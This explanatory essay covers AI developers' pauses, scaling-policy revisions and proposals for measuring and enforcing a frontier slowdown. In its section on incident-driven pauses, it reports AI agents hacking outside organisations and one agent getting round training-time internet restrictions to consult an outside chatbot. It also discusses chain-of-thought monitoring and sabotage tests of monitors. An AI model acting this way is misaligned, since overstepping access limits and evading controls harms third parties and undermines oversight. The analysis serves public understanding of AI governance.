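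Courts could also impose a halt. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a Californian state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, as Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports. They argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's property. Their case is consistent with the subscribers' lawsuit, because a company that obeys a court order has not conspired with anyone. But a judge with much less technical knowledge than the companies would have to decide when training could resume.

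Legally, the safest route is a statute requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capability thresholds. Companies would then be obeying the law instead of an agreement with their rivals. A statute would also bind companies that reject a joint slowdown, such as Meta. The leaders would still lobby over the thresholds, but Cohere and Bellamy's institute could lobby too, and legislators could exempt both until their models approached the frontier.

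## What have companies done when restraint was costly?

Until such a statute exists, developers stop only by choice or to keep a promise. Anthropic made the best-known promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In that policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by the harm they could do, borrowing from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. An ASL-2 model, such as the Claude of that time, might offer some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic had to be able to protect such a model from theft before training it. It could release the model only if experts inside and outside the company had attacked its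 safeguards and found no risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's policy was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

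Anthropic began revising the details of its 2023 policy within about a year. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had failed to follow the policy to the letter. One was finishing a round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model. Less than two months later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that detailed ASL-4 tests still didn't exist, and a spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". In the month of the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

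Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes, and some of them are good. Finishing a test three days late put nobody in danger, and thorough tests twice a year are probably better than rushed ones four times a year. The timing of the 2025 changes is harder to defend, because Anthropic loosened two requirements within weeks of having to meet them. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have loosened them without the deadline.

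### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research, but admitted on its policy page that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. The recommendations for every developer are much more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, but concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments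 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement of the new version. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with human participants took so long that stronger models came out before the results were ready. The federal government had done little about safety. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest levels of its old policy alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

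Anthropic says that it met the ASL-3 standard under its old policy at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. This supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top, at least for safeguards that a company can afford.

### What if a rival is careless?

OpenAI had made its own promises depend on competitors ten months earlier. Its equivalent policy is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks dangerous capabilities, including help with biological and chemical weapons. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to do four things:

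- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism immediately. The conditions make the clause less permissive than it first sounds, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them. The last condition is also weak. If a rival's safeguards stopped half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the condition by stopping 60%, even if it had previously insisted on 99%. The third condition ought to prevent that, but once one dangerous system is available, each company can argue that its own adds little risk, even though several such systems could together add a lot.

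The table compares what the policies promise in three situations. Anthropic's current promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which the company defines roughly as models that can compress two years of past AI progress into one.

| Situation | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is clearly ahead | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Safeguards first | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead has gone |
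| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Safeguards first | Delay until its own are at least as strong |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | May lower its requirements | No promise to delay |

Anthropic therefore gave up its promise in the situation where keeping it would hurt the company most. The remaining promise is to wait only until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so a three-month lead would commit it to a delay of less than three months.

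Anthropic has also had trouble defining which models these promises apply to. In July it specified that the threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI was speeding up research dramatically but other factors kept overall progress steady. In the autumn the non-profit METR, which measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which compares AI progress with that of 2018 to 2024 rather than with one company's pace a year earlier. But Anthropic may soon have to decide whether its promises apply to its own models.

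In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it published the change and its reasons. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so before the promise is tested. But people had relied on the 2023 version because it applied regardless of what other companies did. A conditional promise can reassure a rival that would also like to wait, as in a stag hunt, but it gives the public little protection if even one strong competitor refuses to wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* made this objection to Anthropic's June offer to slow down if others did, calling it a pledge "that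 never has to be kept".

Later versions of the policy have softened the change a little. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and in July it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the table doesn't cover. That leaves the decision to its executives and directors, who would have been just as free to make it without a policy.

### Promises made together

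In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July and from another eight companies in September. The companies promised to test models before release, protect them from theft and earn public trust, for example by publishing what their models could and could not do. None of the commitments required a company to stop training. The July version also covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so a company that was catching up could release a dangerous model without breaking the commitments.

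In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures using a detailed scheme for the eight commitments. There were 16 companies by then, because Apple had signed in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

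A company scores zero on this scheme if it published nothing that earned a point, though it might still guard its models well and choose not to explain how. The scores are therefore better evidence of openness than of safety. A company can raise its score by publishing a document, which takes far less sacrifice than delaying a product.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, made commitments that went further. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. The promise made no exception for cases where rivals were careless, so it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's version 3.0 or OpenAI's clause on adjusting requirements. But each company chose its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for ignoring them.

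The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and campaigns for stricter limits on AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts marks each company from A to F on dozens of indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. In both 2025 editions, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. These grades predate the incidents and pauses of 2026.

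The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls and audits but, unlike the Seoul commitments, doesn't say when a developer must stop. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to those in his plan for embedded evaluators. Like the earlier promises, the accord carries no penalties.

### Pauses after something went wrong

Several of the companies had already held back before they signed the accord, mostly after their models had hacked other organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Nine days later Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. In August Meta said its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

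OpenAI responded first by pausing the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported on 18 August that the pause lasted two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The pause may have delayed GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, so the company had a new flagship model to sell within days of resuming.

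Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests by outside organisations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated task, such as repairing a program, in which a model practises and earns rewards. Anthropic announced these measures at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Other training could continue, so Anthropic probably lost less than it would have by stopping a model's training entirely.

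OpenAI's second pause, in late September, was broader. The company stopped other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It kept selling its existing models. This was the most expensive of the three pauses if it lasted more than a few weeks, because OpenAI's next products depended on the affected models. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position but has not published a figure.

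News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns and that OpenAI wanted to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI gave up a product that customers would have paid for almost immediately. The decision is also unusual because the researchers raised their concerns before the model reached the public, although OpenAI had already had two months of trouble with other agents.

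Meta's months-long delay of Muse is harder to classify, because Zuckerberg didn't give enough detail to show whether a particular incident caused it, what else Meta's researchers were doing, or what Meta lost by it. Meta had also been trailing its rivals, and a company that isn't ready to compete loses less by waiting.

### Restraint in advance

Companies have a strong interest in pausing after an incident, whatever they think about long-term risks, because an agent that hacks strangers can lead to lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny and may frighten customers. Holding back before anything has gone wrong is better evidence that a company will accept a loss to avoid a danger. Early examples of such restraint were short.

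In February 2025, safety staff at Anthropic warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Amodei was completing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, reports that he ordered more tests and found the decision "painful". After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

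In July that year, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model for the second time that summer, saying the company needed to run more safety tests. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reports that the model had been due the following week. Caution was especially valuable because OpenAI could not have recalled the model after release. OpenAI released two open-weight models before the end of the year.

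Anthropic's delay was the longest. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The model was dangerous because it was skilled at hacking. Members of Project Glasswing had access during the delay, which didn't slow Anthropic's own research with the model.

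### The six-week delay

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, which restricts development as well as release. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with the progress by January.

During the delay, Anthropic has been moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security and related work. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei thinks that number is typical of what AI is now finding across the industry. The repairs are a good use of the time, but they also mean that Anthropic trained its earlier models on systems with thousands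 of undiscovered weaknesses.

Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research during the training delay, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. The hold may cost more than the training delay in the short term, since it affects what Anthropic can sell now.

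Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair comparison with rivals, but the loss is small relative to Anthropic's own speed. If the company now advances twice as fast as it did a year ago and made no progress for six weeks, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at the old speed.

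Shareholders did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay, which added about $3.6 billion to his stake. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global ones. The rise therefore doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they can hardly have expected it to do serious damage.

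Tech Trenches also asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see the training start. The best evidence is the prospectus, in which Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. A company that lies in a prospectus risks being sued, so Anthropic very probably did move the date. Outsiders still can't tell whether late chips or unfinished data would have held up the training anyway.

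### The decisions nobody announces

Every pause described here is public because a company disclosed it or a journalist found out. Companies have little reason to announce that executives refused a delay their safety staff asked for. Suppose Anthropic held back five times in two years. That would be an excellent record if its staff had asked for six delays and a poor one if they had asked for 50, but outsiders would see only the five delays either way.

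Even serious incidents can stay hidden for months. Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies during a test in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google made any decisions about Gemini's training that summer without public scrutiny. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Some apparent restraint wasn't voluntary, such as the staggered release of GPT-5.6. Zvi thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious.

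The public record contradicts the claim that no company can slow down alone. Anthropic postponed its next model while Google was releasing new ones, although Anthropic's own policy didn't require the delay. OpenAI gave up a product that was almost ready. In 2025 Anthropic loosened its promises as they were about to restrict it, but in 2026 it did somewhat more than it had promised.

But both companies held back when they had large revenues and some of the strongest models on the market, and most of the known pauses lasted weeks. None of these pauses shows what either company would do if a delay meant losing a year of growth or letting a less careful rival take a lasting lead. In those circumstances, OpenAI has reserved the right to lower its requirements, and Anthropic no longer promises to wait.

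## How could a slowdown be measured, checked and enforced?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and OpenAI each published a proposal for limits that would apply to every frontier developer. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for a federal law. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman asked developers to agree on common standards. Amodei is more specific about who would enforce the limits, and OpenAI about how to measure a model's capability.

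### Amodei's five rules

Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would have five parts:

1. *Risk assessment.* A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release. It would also report serious incidents.
2. *Testing and audits.* Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
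3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would give outside experts access similar to an employee's.
4. *A speed limit.* A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later ones. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. *Pacing.* An agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block models that passed one without a matching improvement in safeguards.

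Unlike Amodei's June plan, this one explicitly covers training and internal use. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), regulators would have to follow a defined administrative process before blocking anything, which would give a company some protection from an official who dislikes it. Companies would disclose serious incidents publicly but could limit the most sensitive material to evaluators or regulators.

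Amodei gives no values for the thresholds in the fifth rule. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, points out that Amodei concedes the necessary measures are still in development. Desai says nobody can enforce the rule until they exist. He is right, but regulators could start on the first three rules without a precise scale of capability.

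The speed limit needs only a rough scale for deciding when a model is "much more capable". A company might try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to trigger it. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

### What a waiting period would do

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. How much the waiting period slows development depends on how quickly AI can help build its successor.

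The waiting rule has most effect in the runaway case that Amodei fears. If a new generation of models takes 180 days to develop, a 90-day wait extends that to 270 days and reduces the pace by a third, while the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself reduces it by about 7%. If AI improves until each model can build its successor in 14 days, there would be 26 generations a year without a wait, 13 with a 14-day wait, and three or four with a 90-day wait.

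These figures assume that research on capability stops during each wait. A company's staff would keep working with the previous model, so the slowdown would be smaller. Even so, the legal wait would answer much of Häggström's complaint about Anthropic's 14 days. Over the six generations in his example, waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "year or two" that Amodei wants to gain. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may also lengthen its own wait over time.

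The exemption for safety work will be hard to police. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety and which improves capability. If a new model finds errors in the code that trains its successor, fixing them may make the successor both safer and more capable. An outside evaluator would need records of what the new model did during the wait, and would still have to judge some difficult cases.

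### OpenAI's movable limits

Altman and Brockman propose two principles. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Developers could raise the limit as they grew more confident in their safety techniques and as people became more capable. The second is that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

Altman expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress at first. He wrote on X that society will then have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). He called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

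Altman and Brockman leave the final decision to society, but they do not ask for a law or name an institution that could make it. They want common standards partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind careless ones, but a careless company could refuse to adopt them. Amodei welcomed the voluntary White House accord but argued that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That is his main reason for wanting a law.

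OpenAI's condition for passing the first threshold is about how well developers can monitor models. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. Brockman told an interviewer that this method may become less effective as advanced models do more computation without writing it down, Business Today reports. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wants developers to stay below a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*).

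A milestone would need a test. For example, researchers could instruct a model to secretly sabotage 100 tasks and count how many cases a monitor caught. But catching 99 would only show that the monitor works against the kinds of sabotage researchers had thought of. A model that deceived people without being told to might do it differently.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI wants to define its thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ".

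A base model reads some text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To measure perplexity, researchers use text that the model didn't see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

Researchers take the negative logarithm of each probability, average the results and take the exponential of the average. Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.693, which average 0.924, and the exponential of that is about 2.52. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower scores are better.

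OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, also called *cross-entropy loss*, which would be 0.924 in this example. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors, or equivalently better compressors. The two are equivalent because predictable text takes less space to store. A token with a probability of 0.5 needs one bit and one with a probability of 0.25 needs two, so an ideal compressor could store the three tokens above in four bits.

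The table gives some of OpenAI's scores, with perplexity worked out on the assumption that the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
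| Expected models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Not yet known |

The scores change much less than the abilities do. Pachocki stresses that it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Developers could agree not to train a model that scores below 0.70 until they can monitor it properly, but they would be setting that limit without knowing which abilities might appear below it. Pachocki thinks they may not have long to decide, because AI could help researchers find many improvements to pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

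### Comparing one company's score with another's

Companies divide text into tokens differently, and this alone changes the perplexity. Suppose two equally good models each give a certain word a probability of 1/16. If the first model's software splits the word into three tokens and the second's splits it into two, their perplexities are 2.52 and 4. Regulators could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

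Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI uses a snapshot of its own code, which it has kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. It can hardly give that code to its competitors, and a company that had the test text could train on it and get an artificially good score. An independent auditor could keep a secret collection of text and test every company's models on it. But a model trained mainly on code would do better on code than on medical papers, so companies would argue about what the auditor should include.

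Comparisons between OpenAI's own models also raise doubts. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the different ways GPT-4 and GPT-4o divide text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes partly from the company's method of measurement. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of test data.

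### What perplexity misses

Perplexity measures pretraining, but companies also improve their models afterwards, especially through reinforcement learning. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from models that reason at length before they answer. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go far beyond GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have made most of that progress.

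A company could do the same deliberately to evade a limit, by stopping pretraining just short of it and putting more computing power into reinforcement learning. The score also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model a company runs or what tools it gives them, and both affect how much damage the model could do.

OpenAI's first principle sets a limit relative to people, so checking it requires a measure that compares models with people. Perplexity can help researchers rank models, but it cannot show how far a model is ahead of people. Researchers could ask a person to guess the next token in a file of code, but they would learn little about how capable that person was.

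Measuring perplexity still has advantages over measuring computing power alone. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If a new method halves the computing power a model needs, developers can build a stronger model without exceeding a cap on computing. A limit on perplexity would account for that improvement if the method applied to pretraining. Developers can also track perplexity during a training run and stop before the model is finished. That makes it useful as an early warning, provided developers also test what the finished model can do. OpenAI proposes to use other evaluations alongside it.

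Publishing the scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because competitors can now see more clearly how strong its models are. Hindustan Times found no comparable figures from other companies. Anthropic could help test the idea by publishing its own figures.

### Embedded evaluators

Whatever measure developers choose, someone has to check that they report it honestly. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei's embedded evaluators would have access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments.

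Anthropic has begun working with evaluators, but Zvi writes that companies have not given them everything an employee would see. Because companies want to protect their trade secrets, full access is expensive and inconvenient even for a company with nothing embarrassing to hide.

In November Amodei suggested that evaluators could come from the government or from private organisations it licenses. Anthropic's policy framework of June would have required developers to hire at least one independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An evaluator that depends on a company for income has a reason not to upset it, and a company that dislikes the findings can look for a more agreeable evaluator next time. It would be safer for the government to collect a fee from every frontier developer and assign the evaluators itself.

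Amodei takes his model from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) reports comments to CNBC by Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert at the University of Wyoming, who thinks the comparison makes his plan look stronger than it is. Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it, whereas Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. If the AI company also chose the evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions, Hill said, they would look much like an internal compliance department.

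Since Hill spoke in September, Amodei has proposed that regulators should be able to block training. This partly answers her, because evaluators could supply the evidence and regulators could give the orders. Hill also acknowledged that banking supervision has failures. Supervisors have not prevented some large banks from collapsing, and critics often accuse them afterwards of having grown too close to the banks. Constant supervision is also expensive, so large companies can afford it more easily than small ones.

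This division of labour works only if evaluators can speak to the regulator without the company's permission. Amodei would let them publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a company used a new model for capability research on the twentieth day of a 60-day wait. Publishing the details might reveal how the company trains its models, so the company could reasonably ask the evaluator to leave them out of the published findings, but it should have no right to keep them from the regulator.

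Evaluators also need access to people inside the company who can stop a project, such as the directors whom Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints or the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation. An evaluator who reported only to the chief executive would rely on the person who had probably approved the project. Direct access to those directors or the committee would make it harder for management to suppress a warning.

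### Audits and risk reports

An embedded evaluator watches a company's daily work, whereas an auditor checks a particular model or claim. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, told CNBC that testers can learn from a model's answers whether it can do a dangerous task. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, they may also need its instructions, tools, permissions, security controls and logs of what it tried to do. Even then, a serious risk might appear only under a combination of conditions nobody had tested.

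Ziegler said that testers can make sure executives know about a risk before a release, but cannot veto the executives' decision. Under Amodei's second rule, a regulator could overrule it.

Zvi's main worry about the required risk assessments is that companies could satisfy the law while revealing very little. He thinks xAI, Meta or Anthropic could do this if they chose to. Anthropic already has a framework for complying with California's SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Independent audits would help, but the law would need to specify who audits a report and what happens if the report is inadequate.

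California will have to answer some of these questions first. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and her co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere expect the state's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Counting computing power

Regulators can also ask how much computing power a company uses. Anthropic's June framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. To be covered, a developer would also need more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research. The spending test would cover a company with rich backers and few customers, which California's revenue threshold can miss.

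A training run of that size is hard to hide. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would need about 290,000 days to complete the run, and 10,000 chips would need 29 days. A regulator could compare the developer's report with the records of chip suppliers, cloud providers and electricity companies. To deceive the regulator, the developer would need several other companies to lie as well.

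But these records do not show whether a company used its chips to train a new model, run safety tests or answer customers' questions. The threshold also becomes less useful as training grows more efficient, because a developer can build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. Anthropic proposed reviewing its criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing computing thresholds with measures of capability. In November Amodei again preferred capability thresholds to caps on computing. Until those thresholds exist, regulators can at least use reports of computing use to decide which companies to inspect.

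### Checking another country

An agreement with China would need stronger checks, because neither government could send police into the other's data centres. Amodei accepts that any agreement with an authoritarian government must deal with the risk of secret violations. He has praised the new hotline that lets the United States and China report AI incidents, but it depends on each side being honest about its own mistakes.

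In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want the United States to speed up the development of technologies that would let parties that distrust each other verify an agreement. They remain unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, but they support this preparation because their preferred form of pacing would be impossible without it.

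Inspectors could check some promises much more easily than others. They could count the chips in a large data centre, and the building's electricity use would help show whether the chips were running. They would have to test a model to find out whether it had passed a capability threshold, and its owner might fear that they would steal it. Small experiments on better training methods would be even harder to detect. A first treaty could therefore probably limit large training runs more reliably than it could limit the automated research that worries Amodei most.

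### Who should enforce the limits?

The companies themselves, a standards body, a national government or several governments together could enforce a slowdown.

| Form | Who decides | Who can defect | Power of the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among companies | Their executives | Any member, or a company that never joined | Few formal powers, but joint control of the pace |
| Standards body | Its board | Companies that can sell models without its approval | Can delay a competitor's product if approval is compulsory |
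| National law | Legislators, an agency and the courts | Foreign developers, or a government that stops enforcing the law | Can stop any developer in the country |
| Treaty | Governments, above all the United States and China | A state that cheats or withdraws | Small if each state polices itself, very large if one body controls data centres |

An agreement among companies would be the quickest to start, but a company would be most tempted to leave when restraint became expensive. Meta has already rejected a joint slowdown. Effective penalties would also increase the antitrust risk. Lawyers now advise on that risk in articles such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

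A standards body such as the one Hassabis proposes could gather technical experts and revise its tests faster than a legislature could amend a law. As long as its tests were voluntary, it would have the same trouble with companies that stayed out. If the government made the tests compulsory, the body would gain real power over the industry, and its board members' ties to the companies would matter much more.

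National law is the only one of these that could reliably bind every American developer. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that it would make the regulator a single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. That is a little unfair, since Amodei's plan requires a defined process and he asked in June for protections against political favouritism. But the Trump administration has already used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models for several weeks, so the danger of arbitrary decisions is real.

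In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI because it threatens their monopoly on violence. He accepts that the security risks are real, but warns that trusting the state blindly could leave the technology with the intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants security measures that also distribute some power.

Amodei's plan does this in two ways. States could pass stricter rules than the federal government, so a president who neglected safety could not prevent California from acting. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused by not taking reasonable care, even if they had obeyed every regulation, so the courts would keep some power. Congress could also have one agency set the thresholds and another block models, and let companies appeal to a judge.

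The power to block a model is also narrower than control of a central government project, because officials could stop a company from using the model without automatically getting to use it themselves. They could still abuse this power by blocking one company and approving its rival, so they should have to publish their reasons and apply the same tests to both.

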